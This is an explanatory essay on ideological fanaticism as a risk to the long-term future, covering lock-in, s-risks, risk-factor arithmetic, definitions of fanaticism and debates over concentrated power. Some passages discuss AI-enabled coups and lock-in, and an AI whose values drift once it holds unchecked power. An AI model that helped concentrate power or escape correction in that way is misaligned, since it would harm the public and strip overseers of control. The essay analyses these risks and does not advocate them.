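# Ideological fanaticism as a risk factor for the long-term future

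## Where the idea came from and the concepts it uses

Ideological fanaticism is adherence to an ideology marked by high degrees of dogmatic certainty, division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and readiness to use any means. Scholars have mostly studied its past effects, usually in Nazism, Stalinism and religious persecution. Since about 2020, a few writers have asked how it could affect the distant future. They fear that fanatics might gain control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and use it to entrench their values permanently. The fullest statement of this view is *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which David Althaus and co-authors published in early 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Much of the literature on the subject first appeared on these online forums rather than in journals.

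### Longtermism, existential risk and lock-in

Most of these writers start from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is one of the most important moral tasks today. Longtermists hold that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that what people do today can make a lasting difference to their lives. The last claim is the hardest to defend, because the effects of most actions fade or cancel out within decades. Longtermists therefore look for the few events whose effects would last. Human extinction is the clearest example, and the rise of a system of values that nobody could ever replace would be another.

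Such events are improbable in any given year, and longtermists usually weigh them by expected value, multiplying the size of an outcome by its probability. A podcast interview from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, gives the example of choosing between a guarantee of saving one life and a 1% chance of saving 110, which saves 1.1 lives on average. A risk-averse person who wants to have made a difference would take the guarantee, but the speaker asks whether an altruist should care about being the one who makes the difference.

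Decision theorists use "fanaticism" in a different sense, to mean letting a tiny probability of a huge payoff outweigh a modest benefit that is certain. A gentle and open-minded person might accept a decision rule with this feature, which is separate from the zealotry discussed here.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The second half of this definition is why ideology can count as a source of existential risk. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to establish the term, listed four kinds of existential catastrophe in a 2013 paper: extinction, permanent stagnation, "flawed realisation" and later ruin. In a flawed realisation, humanity survives and reaches a very high level of technology but ends up in a bad condition that cannot improve. Billions of well-fed people could live in such a world, and it would still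 count as a catastrophe because better futures were no longer possible.

Lock-in closes off those futures. It is a state in which nobody can change, or is at all likely to change, some set of values or institutions for an extremely long time. This is a much stronger condition than lasting a long time. One family has ruled North Korea since 1948, for example, but a botched succession, a mutiny or a foreign invasion could still end its rule. A locked-in regime would have no such weak points, and several writers suspect that AI could remove them, for instance by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might otherwise disobey. Lock-in is not bad by definition, since a permanent and effective ban on slavery would qualify. The worry is about which values get locked in, and whether anyone had the chance to examine them first.

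An s-risk (short for "suffering risk") is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has occurred. Some s-risks are also existential risks, such as a permanent tyranny that tortured people in enormous numbers. Extinction by asteroid would be an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk, since nobody would be left to suffer. Some would say that an s-risk had come true if the future contained an astronomical amount of misery alongside a great deal of happiness, even if humanity had fulfilled most of its potential. Writers on the subject sort s-risks by their origin. In an agential s-risk, somebody wants the suffering to happen. In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is a by-product of something else, as when the demand for cheap meat leads to the suffering of farmed animals. Natural s-risks arise without anyone causing them. Fanaticism matters mainly for agential s-risks, because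 some fanatics believe that their enemies deserve to suffer.

Two further terms come from the study of AI. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition refers to effects, so a system could meet it without resembling a human mind. Intent alignment means that an AI system tries to do what its principal (the person or group it serves) wants. Much technical work on AI safety aims at this because a powerful system that pursued some other goal could be disastrous. But the definition places no condition on what the principal wants, so an AI that helped a dictator find and arrest his critics, as he wished, could be perfectly intent-aligned.

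### Risk factors and how Toby Ord measures them

People who see ideological fanaticism as a threat to the long-term future tend to class it as a risk factor, meaning a condition that raises the probability of catastrophe without being one itself. They do so because fanaticism does not kill people the way an asteroid or an engineered virus does. The philosopher Toby Ord defined the concept of a risk factor precisely in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, by analogy with public health, where smoking and poor diet raise the risk of many diseases at once. His main example was war between great powers, which need not destroy humanity but could push states to build more destructive weapons and break off the cooperation that keeps other dangers in check.

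Ord measures the contribution of a factor F to the probability of an existential catastrophe X as a difference between two probabilities:

contribution of F = Pr(X, with F at its present level) − Pr(X, with F at its lowest feasible level)

The lowest feasible level of a risk factor will rarely be zero. No policy could remove every fanatic, for example, so the measure is how much safer humanity would be if it reduced fanaticism as far as it realistically could. Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, and guessed that his estimate would fall by roughly a tenth if he knew that the great powers would not fight each other in that time. On these figures, great-power war contributes a little over one and a half percentage points of the risk.

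The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the probability of an existential catastrophe this century is currently 10%, and would be 8% if fanaticism fell to its lowest feasible level. Fanaticism then contributes 2 percentage points. Suppose also that reducing great-power war as far as possible, without changing fanaticism, would lower the probability from 10% to 9%, a contribution of 1 point. Tackling both would lower the probability by less than 3 points, because some catastrophes need both factors, such as when a fanatical government starts a war that leads to ruin. Removing either factor prevents that outcome, so it is counted in both contributions. If tackling both lowered the probability to 7.5%, the joint reduction would be 2.5 points and the overlap would be half a point.

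Ord also considers how far the risk would rise if the factor got as bad as it could. In the invented example, a world as fanatical as it could plausibly become might face a 25% risk, 15 points above the present. This second figure could matter more than the first for a factor that is weak now but might grow stronger again, and Althaus and co-authors think fanaticism has much less influence today than it had in the past.

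The subtraction is harder than it looks, because people who imagine a world with less fanaticism usually also imagine stronger courts, freer newspapers and less poverty, which might account for much of the added safety. Crediting the difference to fanaticism requires holding those other conditions fixed, which is hard because fanatics destroy courts and weak courts make it easier for fanatics to gain power. Much of the disagreement about whether fanaticism deserves separate treatment is about this problem. Althaus and co-authors do not quantify fanaticism's contribution in Ord's sense, so they rely on historical evidence and arguments about mechanisms.

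### From dystopia to fanaticism, 2020 to 2026

The fear of permanent tyranny is older than this literature, and its best-known expression is Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks" listed a repressive totalitarian world regime among the existential risks, and the economist Bryan Caplan wrote a chapter on "the totalitarian threat" for a 2008 collection on global catastrophic risks. In *The Precipice*, Ord listed "unrecoverable dystopia" alongside extinction and the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and he divided such dystopias into three types according to whether their inhabitants want them. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the world as it is, but people cannot coordinate to change it, perhaps because whoever tries first would lose out to competitors. In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants it and imposes it on everybody else. In a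 desired dystopia, most people want it but are mistaken, for example because the whole world has permanently adopted one fundamentalist religion.

Fanaticism is not a separate category here, since Ord classifies dystopias by whether people consent to them, not by what their rulers believe. It could lead to either of the last two types. A fanatical party that seized power would begin with an enforced dystopia, which might become a desired one if its schools and censors shaped people's beliefs for a few generations. This possible shift is part of what makes ideology a distinct worry, because the people best placed to object may come to approve.

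In January 2020, a few weeks before Ord's book came out, the philosopher William MacAskill gave a brief version of the later argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that the rise of fascism and Stalinism was a bigger deal in the twentieth century than the invention of nuclear weapons, because an ideology only has to survive by its own strength until some "eternal lock-in event" makes it permanent. If a government in 1940 could have made its rule permanent by technical means, the slow decline that ended Soviet communism fifty years later would never have had time to take effect.

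MacAskill made the comparison in an interview and gave no estimate to support it. The comparison also depends heavily on timing. If no lock-in event ever comes, or if it comes after the ideology has faded, the ideology is one more episode in history, however terrible. The remark changes the question about a movement from how long it can survive unaided to how likely it is to hold power at the moment of lock-in.

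Later in 2020, Althaus and Tobias Baumann, who both work on reducing s-risks, approached the problem through personality in their forum post "Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors". They used "malevolence" as shorthand for marked narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy or sadism. They pointed out that dictators with such traits contributed to some of the worst catastrophes on record, and argued that malevolent people with access to transformative AI could cause existential catastrophes and vast suffering. Their proposals included research on tests of malevolence that a subject cannot fake, which institutions might use to screen candidates for positions of great power.

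Personality explains leaders better than it explains movements. Stalin and Hitler needed millions of helpers, most of whom were not psychopaths. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes the followers of such movements as often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, with careerists and conformists among them. Sincere believers can do terrible things because they believe it is their duty, and a test for sadism would not identify them.

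Meanwhile, people who worked on AI had begun to ask whose wishes an aligned system should serve. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, said in a 2023 interview that he strongly disagreed with the view that all will be well once AI does what humans want. He said that some people have nasty intentions and would still have them if they knew more, and that others would build an AI to promote their religion and would not want it to question that religion. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, observed that some people use "alignment" to mean an AI that follows instructions like a good employee, while others mean one that acts on the correct values. Karnofsky replied that he was not sure the second was a coherent target.

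Althaus brought these strands together in a forum note, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. The "long reflection" is a proposed period in which humanity would deliberate about its values before taking irreversible steps. The note starts from an essay that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in January 2024, which examined the hope that the future will go well as long as human hearts are in the driver's seat. "Presumably some human hearts would be bad drivers, too?" Carlsmith asked, and suggested Stalin as an example. Althaus answered that malevolence and ideological fanaticism make a heart a bad driver.

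Althaus conceded that many other things distort human judgement, including bias, confusion and selfishness. He singled out fanaticism and malevolence for two reasons. First, both might survive a long reflection unchanged, because fanatical ideologies forbid doubt and some malevolent people approve of their own malevolence. Second, both can lead people to see harm as good. A selfish person who controlled a galaxy might waste it, whereas someone who thinks unbelievers deserve torment might deliberately fill it with suffering.

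A commenter on the note doubted that deliberate harm should get so much of the attention. The commenter wrote that technical progress does not reliably make people kinder, with factory farming as the main example, and that the most efficient way to align AI systems might even be to treat them terribly. Althaus agreed that incidental suffering could be very large and said he probably worried about it more than most people in his field, but he still gave priority to deliberate harm. He argued that the more power agents have over the world, the more the world's condition will depend on what they want for its own sake, and that altruists can bargain more easily with someone who is indifferent to suffering than with someone who wants it. This reply is persuasive for a future in which a few agents control nearly everything, but if many agents compete and none is in charge, most of the harm could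 still be a by-product.

In the note, Althaus also sometimes called malevolence and fanaticism "inner existential risks", because they arise in human goals and beliefs, as opposed to "outer" ones such as asteroids, pathogens and runaway technology. The terms did not catch on. He admitted that the line between inner and outer risks was blurry, since human minds also invented nuclear weapons, and that he was leaving out political and economic systems. That omission is awkward because these systems shape what people believe, and critics of the fanaticism thesis think the real danger lies in them.

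Althaus ended the note with the hope of writing more about fanaticism in particular, and the 2026 report is the result. It still treats malevolence as a related danger but focuses on ideology. A footnote to the note listed eight typical features of fanatical ideologies, from unquestioning belief to the use of propaganda. The report uses three traits, which it calls the "fanatical triad". It also adds evidence that the earlier texts lacked, including a count of mass killings since 1800 and a survey on attitudes to eternal punishment.

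## What counts as ideological fanaticism

### The fanatical triad

Dogmatic certainty, the first trait of the triad, is the belief that some authority, such as a holy book, a party or a leader, cannot be wrong and that doubting it is wicked. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s and called their party Angkar, had the slogan "Angkar is an organization that cannot make mistakes". People who believe this learn little from failures, such as bad harvests, because they have to blame someone else for them.

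Manichean tribalism combines total devotion to the group with hatred of its enemies, whom fanatics blame for what is wrong. The list of enemies tends to grow. Stalin, for example, had Trotskyists executed, although they were communists who shared most of his doctrine. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) suggests that this happens partly because members compete to prove their loyalty by taking more extreme positions than one another and punishing the slightest dissent.

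The third trait is a willingness to use any means. Most people are reluctant to hurt others, and laws and moral codes strengthen that reluctance. But someone who expects victory to bring paradise can argue that no restraint is worth keeping. Some fanatics go further and treat mercy as a fault. In 1918 the Bolshevik newspaper *Krasnaya Gazeta* promised to make Bolshevik hearts "cruel, hard, and immovable" and called for "floods of the blood of the bourgeois".

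Althaus and co-authors argue that the most dangerous form of fanaticism requires high levels of all three traits. Someone who lacks certainty may change their mind, someone who lacks hatred has no motive for mass harm, and the hatred of someone unwilling to use violence has no effect. They also treat each trait as a matter of degree. Nearly everybody is somewhat overconfident and favours their own group, so a mild form of fanaticism may be part of human nature.

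A high score on one trait therefore cannot make up for a low score on another. On an invented scale from 0 to 10, a recluse who scores 10 for certainty, 10 for hatred and 1 for readiness to use violence has the same total as a militant who scores 7 on each, but only the militant is a fanatic in the relevant sense. The lowest of the three scores is thus a better guide than their sum. Althaus and co-authors set no cut-off and say that no clear line exists, so any count of fanatics depends heavily on where the counter draws one.

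### Sacred values and fragile identities

Locke, Hume and Kant, among other philosophers, explained fanaticism as a failure of reason. On their account, the fanatic commits completely to an ideal, refuses to expose it to criticism, and justifies it by a non-rational authority, such as private revelation. Paul Katsafanas (2019) replies in *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* that this describes a "true believer", who could be tolerant and peaceful.

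One of Katsafanas's main examples is Charles Freeman, a farmer and mail carrier in a Massachusetts village, whose case a Boston medical journal reported in 1880. Freeman came to believe that God was testing him as he had tested Abraham, and he stabbed his sleeping daughter to death. He expected her to rise on the third day. When she did not, he calmly explained that "day" had a scriptural sense and that he did not know how long it was. Katsafanas notes that such people's reasoning fails only locally. They can pursue their goals quite sensibly and explain away contrary evidence with some skill. He thinks Freeman is clearly a fanatic if anyone is. But the triad fits Freeman badly, because he had no hated enemy and killed a child he loved.

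Katsafanas builds his own account on the idea of a sacred value, a value its holder refuses to trade against anything else, whatever the price. Katsafanas, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Fanaticism*, sets three conditions for one:

- It is inviolable. The holder may not sacrifice it for an ordinary value, however much of the ordinary value is on offer.
- It is incontestable. The holder may not even contemplate trading it for most other values.
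- It is dialectically invulnerable. The holder may discuss objections to it, but no argument would make him give it up.

A person can reason a great deal and still meet the third condition. Before murdering 77 people in Norway in 2011, Anders Breivik sent out a manifesto of some 1,500 pages. He argued for his commitments, but they did not depend on whether his arguments succeeded.

Sacred values are common, and most people who hold them are not fanatics. Many parents, for example, would refuse to sell a child at any price and would be disgusted by the offer. Katsafanas distinguishes fanatics by their fragility. A fanatic would lose his sense of who he is if he gave up his sacred value, and he thinks the value is in danger when other people do not accept it. He also identifies with a group that shares it. Katsafanas contrasts this with his own certainty that the Earth is round, which no number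 of flat-earthers could make him anxious about.

This account also explains how certainty might turn into hatred. Someone tells an unhappy group that their worth depends on a certain value, that outsiders are attacking it, and that these attacks cause all their troubles. People who accept the story have a reason to defend the value and hate the outsiders. They also find it hard to stop believing, because they would have to reinterpret their whole lives. On this view, the first two traits of the triad have a common cause, which may be why they so often occur together.

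### Experiments on certainty and opposition

Psychologists Gollwitzer, Olcaysoy Okten and colleagues (2022) tested a related idea in nine studies with 3,277 participants in total. In *Discordant Knowing*, they proposed that fanaticism grows out of feeling certain about something while believing that most other people reject it, a state they called "discordant knowing".

In the first study, participants wrote down something important that they were certain about, or something they believed but had doubts about. They then imagined a world in which most people said this was unknowable or, in one condition, knowable, and rated how they would behave there. The researchers averaged three indicators (aggression, determination to ignore other people, and willingness to join an extreme group) into a fanaticism score from 1 to 7. The next three studies varied the design, and two of them used political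 opinions.

| Average fanaticism score (1–7) | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, and most people disagree | 3.43 | 3.54 | 3.74 | 3.20 |
| Doubtful, and most people disagree | 2.85 | 2.55 | 3.12 | 2.52 |
| Certain, and most people agree | 2.13 | 1.93 | 2.36 | 2.79 |
| Doubtful, and most people agree | – | – | 2.34 | – |

Certainty and opposition together produced the highest score every time. Gollwitzer and colleagues think this is because the combination makes people feel threatened, as if the world were trying to take a truth away from them. In the second study, they asked an additional group to reinterpret the disagreement in a more positive light, and that group scored 2.89 instead of 3.54. In the third study, people facing a single opponent scored 3.31, compared with 3.74 for those facing a majority.

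The sixth study used a real dispute, the 2020 US presidential election. Before the result was known, Americans read a fictitious research report, which told some of them that most people thought nobody could know whether the reader's candidate would be the better president. This message made readers more fanatical only if they had given their certainty the highest possible rating. A similar study on abortion found much the same. These results support the idea that fanaticism requires very high certainty.

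The effects are modest and may not last. Even the highest average in the table is below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant still leaned towards rejecting the fanatical responses. Most of the studies asked people what they would do in an imagined situation. PsyPost's *New research has uncovered a psychological mechanism that underlies fanaticism* (2022) reports that the researchers acknowledged they did not know whether the effects were temporary. The last two studies looked at real groups, opponents of vaccines and followers of a fanatical religious group, and found more discordant knowing among the fanatics. But this comparison cannot show whether the discordant knowing or the fanaticism came first, since fanatics may also provoke opposition.

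This work is also difficult to apply to fanatics who rule a country. In the first three studies, people who were certain and had the majority behind them were among the least fanatical, but Red Guards in Mao's China were fanatical with a state and millions of comrades on their side. Gollwitzer and colleagues may have an answer, because they count opposition that people only imagine. A government could keep its supporters feeling opposed by telling them that enemies surround them.

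### Extremism, devotion and the place of violence

In the fourth study, Gollwitzer and colleagues also separated fanaticism from extremism, which they defined as holding unusual views intensely and firmly. They asked participants, on a scale from 1 to 4, whether they would vote for a moderate or a very extreme supporter of their political view. People who were certain chose more extreme candidates than doubters did (2.30), whether the majority was against them (3.00) or with them (3.23). Certainty was enough for extremism in this sense, but the fanaticism score was highest among certain people who also faced opposition.

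Political scientists often use "extremism" differently. Astrid Bötticher's 2017 definition, which Althaus and co-authors quote in full, applies to anti-establishment movements on the edges of society that see politics as a struggle for supremacy. Such movements divide people into friends and foes, refuse to compromise and glorify violence. This comes close to the triad. Bötticher also describes what extremists tend to do once they rule, but the reference to the edges of society might still imply that a movement stops being extremist when it takes power, even if its beliefs haven't changed and it is now at its most dangerous. Althaus and co-authors prefer "fanaticism" because it applies equally well to a sect and a government.

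Other researchers give more weight to the bond between members of a group. The anthropologist Scott Atran and the psychologist Jeremy Ginges write about "devoted actors", who will fight and die for sacred values and for the group that shares them. Identity fusion, an important concept in this work, is a visceral feeling of oneness with a group in which personal and group identity become almost interchangeable. Some theorists now argue that fusion leads to violence when people also believe that another group threatens theirs, particularly if those around them approve of violence. They argue that ideological commitment is a much weaker predictor of violence without fusion and threat. If they are right, the triad gives too much weight to doctrine and too little to loyalty, although its second trait includes some of both.

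Definitions differ most on violence. Althaus and co-authors make willingness to use it one of their three traits. In a 2010 paper, the psychologists Lazar Stankov, Gerard Saucier and Goran Knežević likewise divided the "militant extremist mind-set" into Proviolence, Vile World and Divine Power. Their paper followed 2009 work by Saucier, Stankov and others on patterns of thinking in militant extremism. Gollwitzer and colleagues treat aggression as a sign of fanaticism but distinguish it from discordant knowing, the supposed cause of fanaticism.

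Katsafanas starts from a picture of the fanatic that includes willingness to harm others, but his final conditions (fragility of the self, fragility of the value and group identity) do not mention violence. His account therefore allows for a peaceful fanatic and leaves the frequency of violence among fanatics to be explained. This makes it better suited to studying whether fanaticism causes atrocities. The triad may be more useful for deciding who should never control a powerful weapon, because it includes willingness to use violence, which is what matters for that decision.

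### Four cases

Althaus and co-authors mention a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", who shares the Nazis' beliefs but revises them as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for doing this, can be written as

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of it if the belief is false)

Suppose this man is 99% sure that a Jewish conspiracy rules the world, which gives odds of 99 to 1. He then meets evidence that is 20 times more likely if there is no conspiracy than if there is one. His odds fall to about 5 to 1, or 83%. A second, independent piece of equally strong evidence brings him down to about 20%. If he had started at exactly 100%, no evidence could have lowered his confidence, because his odds would have been infinite.

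The Bayesian Nazi could still kill a great many people before evidence changed his mind. His openness to evidence also wouldn't remove hatred that doesn't rest on a factual belief. Evidence can refute a conspiracy theory, but it can't refute a desire for a group to suffer for its own sake, because that desire involves no prediction. This is why the triad's first trait covers moral as well as factual certainty, although Bayes' rule provides a clear test only for factual certainty.

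Martin Luther King's example shows that strong moral conviction is not enough to make someone a fanatic. His views were radical for his time, and he knew that many Americans opposed them. But according to Althaus and co-authors, he remained open to evidence, worked with people of other races and rejected violence. He may well have held racial equality as a sacred value in Katsafanas's sense. He was also plausibly in a state of discordant knowing, which would mean that this state is not sufficient for fanaticism either. However, Gollwitzer and colleagues cite research that links moral conviction to aggression and violence.

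John Brown is harder to classify. In 1856 the American abolitionist and his sons dragged five supporters of slavery from their homes, questioned them about it, and hacked them to death with swords. Three years later he raided the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry, hoping to start a revolt that would free the slaves. Katsafanas calls him a fanatic in a just cause, comparing fanaticism to stubbornness, a way of holding a goal that can apply to good goals as well as bad ones. The philosopher Quassim Cassam disagrees, because he thinks fanatics by definition serve "perverted ideals".

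The triad does not cover the content of a person's ideals either, so Brown's good cause does not exempt him. He was certain, and he killed people. But he turned to violence because he thought nothing else would end slavery, which is different from being willing to do anything, and his questions suggest he cared what his victims supported, not only which side they were on. He probably scores very high on the first trait and less clearly on the other two. If he does qualify, then some fanatics have been right about the great moral question of their day, and the case against fanaticism has to rest on what happens when fanatics are wrong.

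A careerist official in a fanatical regime may not be a fanatic himself. If he signs deportation orders because he wants a promotion, and would sign release orders for the same reason, he lacks a fanatic's certainty and perhaps the hatred, though his orders are just as deadly. A movement can therefore be fanatical even when many of its members are not. Althaus and co-authors add that such members can become fanatics over time. Some Nazi party members may have begun with moderate prejudices, voiced stronger ones because it helped their careers, and gradually come to believe what they were saying.

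### Objections to the concept

"Fanatic" has a long history as an insult for dissenters. Martin Luther used it for Anabaptists and rebellious peasants, whom he urged all reasonable people to "smite, slay and stab". Hume applied it to Quakers, among others. William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade in Britain, answered the charge in 1816 by writing that if feeling the sufferings of others made him a fanatic, he was "one of the most incurable fanatics ever permitted to be at large". In 1836 the pro-slavery politician John C. Calhoun told the US Senate that abolitionists were waging a war of religious and political fanaticism. The philosopher Justin Steinberg argues, in an essay that Katsafanas summarises, that in early modern Europe the clergy were often the intolerant ones, not the people they called fanatics.

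Katsafanas replies that people also use "psychopath" and "egoist" loosely, but careful writers have still given both words a precise meaning. That is a fair defence of the concept, but writers can still apply a precise definition selectively, and one check is whether they apply it to their own side. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a reader raised the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, which US intelligence encouraged. The reply attributed these and other Cold War atrocities largely to "fanatical anti-communism", especially on the American side. This is even-handed, but anti-communism is not among the three types of ideology that the report holds mainly responsible (fascist ethno-nationalism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism). If the category expands to fit each massacre that someone raises, it may not help predict future ones.

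A more serious objection is that the definition is circular. If fanaticism includes willingness to commit violence, finding that fanatics are violent tells us little. The objection has less force against the claim that fanatics were behind most mass killing. The definition does not make that claim true, because people also kill for money or land, or out of fear. King Leopold II's agents, for example, killed people in the Congo for rubber and profit. But the claim can still become circular if historians infer the perpetrators' fanaticism from the killing itself.

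Althaus and co-authors partly answer this by pointing out that Hitler displayed all three traits in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took power, and that Lenin was calling for a "war of extermination" as early as 1906. These cases show that the traits came before the atrocities, but not how well they predict them, because nobody would now be reading these texts for signs of fanaticism if Hitler and Lenin had remained obscure. To judge that, we would need to compare them with the pamphleteers who wrote similar things and never killed anyone.

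The problem returns when Althaus and co-authors estimate how many fanatics there are today. Their main proxy is support for ideological violence, on the grounds that people who support it usually have the certainty and hatred as well. This reduces three traits to the one closest to the harm they want to explain. Holbrook and Horgan describe a substantial body of scholarship which finds that whether people hold a violent ideology is a poor guide to who will take part in terrorism. This finding helps against the charge of circularity, since it shows that approving of violence and taking part in it are separate, but it also makes the proxy look weaker. That weakness may matter less for governments, because a fanatical leader with an army needs very few supporters who are willing to kill on their own initiative.

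Critics can also object that the triad misses destructive worldviews that people hold calmly. The Nazi "euthanasia" programme killed disabled patients whom many of its doctors regarded as a burden on society, not as evil enemies. Such a doctor might not meet the criterion of Manichean tribalism, even though he did what his most hateful colleagues wanted. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* raised the similar case of "pure conquerors", who want power and have no creed. The reply was that they have no intrinsic reason to make anyone suffer forever and might be willing to reflect on their aims. That is a reason to think that fanatics could do worse things, but indifference to the people in one's way is still dangerous. Malevolence and totalitarian institutions, the usual rival explanations, cover only some of the cases that the triad misses.

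### Measuring fanaticism before the violence

Researchers could avoid most of the circularity by measuring fanaticism before any killing and leaving violence out of the measure. They would score certainty by how people respond to counter-evidence, for instance by asking what would change their minds and checking later whether it did. They would score tribalism by asking whether members of the hated group could ever be forgiven or live as equals. For the third trait, they could ask about acts short of violence, such as lying to the public or cancelling an election. A separate scale for violence, like the Proviolence part of the 2010 questionnaire, would then show whether the other scores predicted it. The same questions would have to work for religious, left-wing, right-wing and mainstream beliefs, or the measure would only reflect its designers' dislike of certain opinions.

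Raters could score past movements on speeches and party programmes written before the movements took power, without knowing who wrote the texts or what happened next. Famous texts would be hard to disguise, so obscure movements would make a better test. Leaders and followers would need separate scores, because some people join a movement to advance their careers rather than out of belief. Most importantly, the sample would have to include movements that never killed anyone.

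Studying only the movements that committed mass killings cannot show whether fanaticism predicts such killings. Suppose that 20 out of 100 movements score high on fanaticism, and that 6 of them later commit mass killings, as do 4 of the other 80. The rate is 30% among fanatical movements and 5% among the rest, so fanaticism is a strong warning sign, even though most fanatical movements kill nobody. If 60 of the 100 movements had scored high and the same 6 had killed, the rate would be 10% in both groups, and the score would not help predict killings. In both cases, someone who studied only the ten killers would find that 60% of them were fanatical.

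## The main views on whether fanaticism is a separate danger

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that fanatics have done terrible things. They disagree about whether fanaticism needs study in its own right, or whether people working on tyranny, cruelty and unsafe AI already cover everything that makes it dangerous. Some critics would put political institutions first. Others think a focus on zealots leads people to judge liberal states too leniently, and others worry more about cruel individuals or AI that nobody controls.

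### Fanaticism as a distinct danger

Earlier writers on political catastrophe mostly compared systems of government. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and co-authors describe these systems with a scale from the political scientist Juan Linz. Liberal democracies, which have competitive elections, civil liberties and checks on power, stand at the open end. Authoritarian states stand in the middle, because one leader or party rules but leaves people some private life. At the closed end are totalitarian states such as Stalin's Soviet Union, which add ideological control and mass mobilization and leave almost no private life at all. Fanaticism has no place on this scale because it is a way of thinking, and a fanatic may live under any government. The case for treating it separately has four premises:

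1. As technology advances, the future depends more and more on the terminal values of the powerful, meaning what they want for its own sake.
2. Fanatics have unusually harmful terminal values and approve of having them.
3. Fanatics build totalitarian systems more often than totalitarian systems produce fanatics.
4. Advanced AI could let one person or a small group do enormous harm without controlling a state.

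The premise about technology starts from the fact that most people still die of things nobody wants, such as disease and old age. Deaths from infection and starvation have fallen dramatically since 1800, largely because people learned how to prevent them. A civilisation with almost complete control over nature would prevent most of these harms, so most of the remaining suffering would be chosen or allowed by somebody. Similarly, Althaus argues that many of today's political disputes are about means, such as how to create jobs or make things affordable. If nobody needed a job and there was plenty of everything, people would mostly disagree about what is worth wanting, and fanatics are the least able to compromise on that.

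According to the premise about fanatics' values, fanatics hold harmful values and also approve of holding them. Someone who feels a cruel urge may be ashamed of it and glad to lose it, but a fanatic who hates unbelievers thinks he ought to hate them, so he has no wish to change.

Althaus and co-authors respond to people who would study only totalitarianism by arguing that fanatics build totalitarian systems. They think that Stalin and Mao, like Hitler and Lenin, were probably fanatics years before they took power. They also argue that fanatics cannot tolerate democracy for long, because someone who believes that a large part of humanity is irredeemably evil will find it monstrous to give those people votes, freedom and equality before the law. They cite surveys in which people with extreme views on the left and right supported democracy less than moderates did.

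The early beliefs of these four men do not explain why they were able to build regimes when so many other fanatics were not. Lenin took power in a state that was losing a world war, and Hitler in a republic with mass unemployment. Althaus and co-authors accept that instability makes fanatical ideologies more attractive. They also think an autocrat can turn his country totalitarian fairly easily because he only has to strengthen the machinery he already has, whereas a leader in a democracy would first have to dismantle its checks on power. Even on their account, then, whether a fanatic can build a regime depends heavily on institutions.

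AI might make institutions matter less in future. If it did the work of soldiers and officials, a fanatic who commanded it would not need a state, and he could become dangerous even in a world with no tyrannical governments left.

The whole case depends on the premise that what the powerful want will shape the future. If fanatics had played a smaller part in founding totalitarian states, they would still be dangerous as owners of a powerful AI. If AI did not free them from needing a state, they could still try to capture one. But if competition forced everyone with power to behave in much the same way, what any of them wanted would matter little. A ruler who spent half his resources on punishing heretics would lose to a rival who spent them on factories. Althaus and co-authors concede in a footnote that evolutionary, economic and other structural forces will largely, though not completely,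 shape what powerful agents want. Given that concession, their argument holds only if somebody eventually becomes secure enough to stop competing and do as he likes.

### Institutions and concentrated power

A second group of writers asks how people gain and keep absolute power, and treats fanatics as only some of the people who might. Bryan Caplan's 2008 chapter on the totalitarian threat belongs here, as does an article on stable totalitarianism that Stephen Clare wrote for 80,000 Hours. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a report on AI-enabled coups, about how a small group could use AI to seize power. Put as premises, the case for starting with power is this:

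1. Nobody can do harm on the largest scale without power that others are unable to resist.
2. The values of the people who hold such power can change, and nobody can reliably predict how.
3. Unchecked power is therefore dangerous whoever holds it.
4. AI makes it easier for a few people to gain unchecked power, whatever they believe.

One commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defended this view, arguing that removing fanaticism would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan, whose armies wanted an empire and did not think their enemies were evil. The commenter considered the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism the biggest atrocities in history and blamed both on an imbalance of power. The Mongols had a very effective way of fighting, and the colonisers had far better technology than the people they conquered. The commenter thought that most wars would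 kill just as many people without ideology, but made an exception for Stalin's Great Purge, which was so useless even to the Soviet state that only ideology could explain it.

The reply was that a wand that might have prevented or softened most of the worst atrocities since 1800 would be well worth having, and that Genghis Khan may be a poor example because some scholars think he came to believe that Heaven had chosen him to rule the world. The commenter thought this was weak evidence of fanaticism, because the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions.

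The two then argued about whether an imbalance of power is dangerous. The reply to the commenter was that equally matched powers fight long and costly wars, whereas a much weaker side submits or loses quickly. The United States was far stronger than any rival from about 1990 to 2015, a period with few wars between states. On this view, an overwhelmingly strong power can bring peace or genocide, depending on its values.

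This example supports the fanaticism thesis less than it appears to. The United States was dominant abroad, but its presidents faced elections, courts and a free press at home, so those years are as much evidence for checks on power as for good values. Peace between states also did not protect the victims of the Rwandan genocide in 1994. The commenter's argument was mostly about whether potential victims can fight back, which the balance between great powers does not determine.

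The commenter's best argument was that values can change over time. If a kind and sensible person or AI held unlimited power, there is no proof that its values would stay the same. To correct it if it changed for the worse, other people would need to be able to influence it against its will, and that ability is power. Keeping a powerful agent benevolent would therefore require spreading power out anyway.

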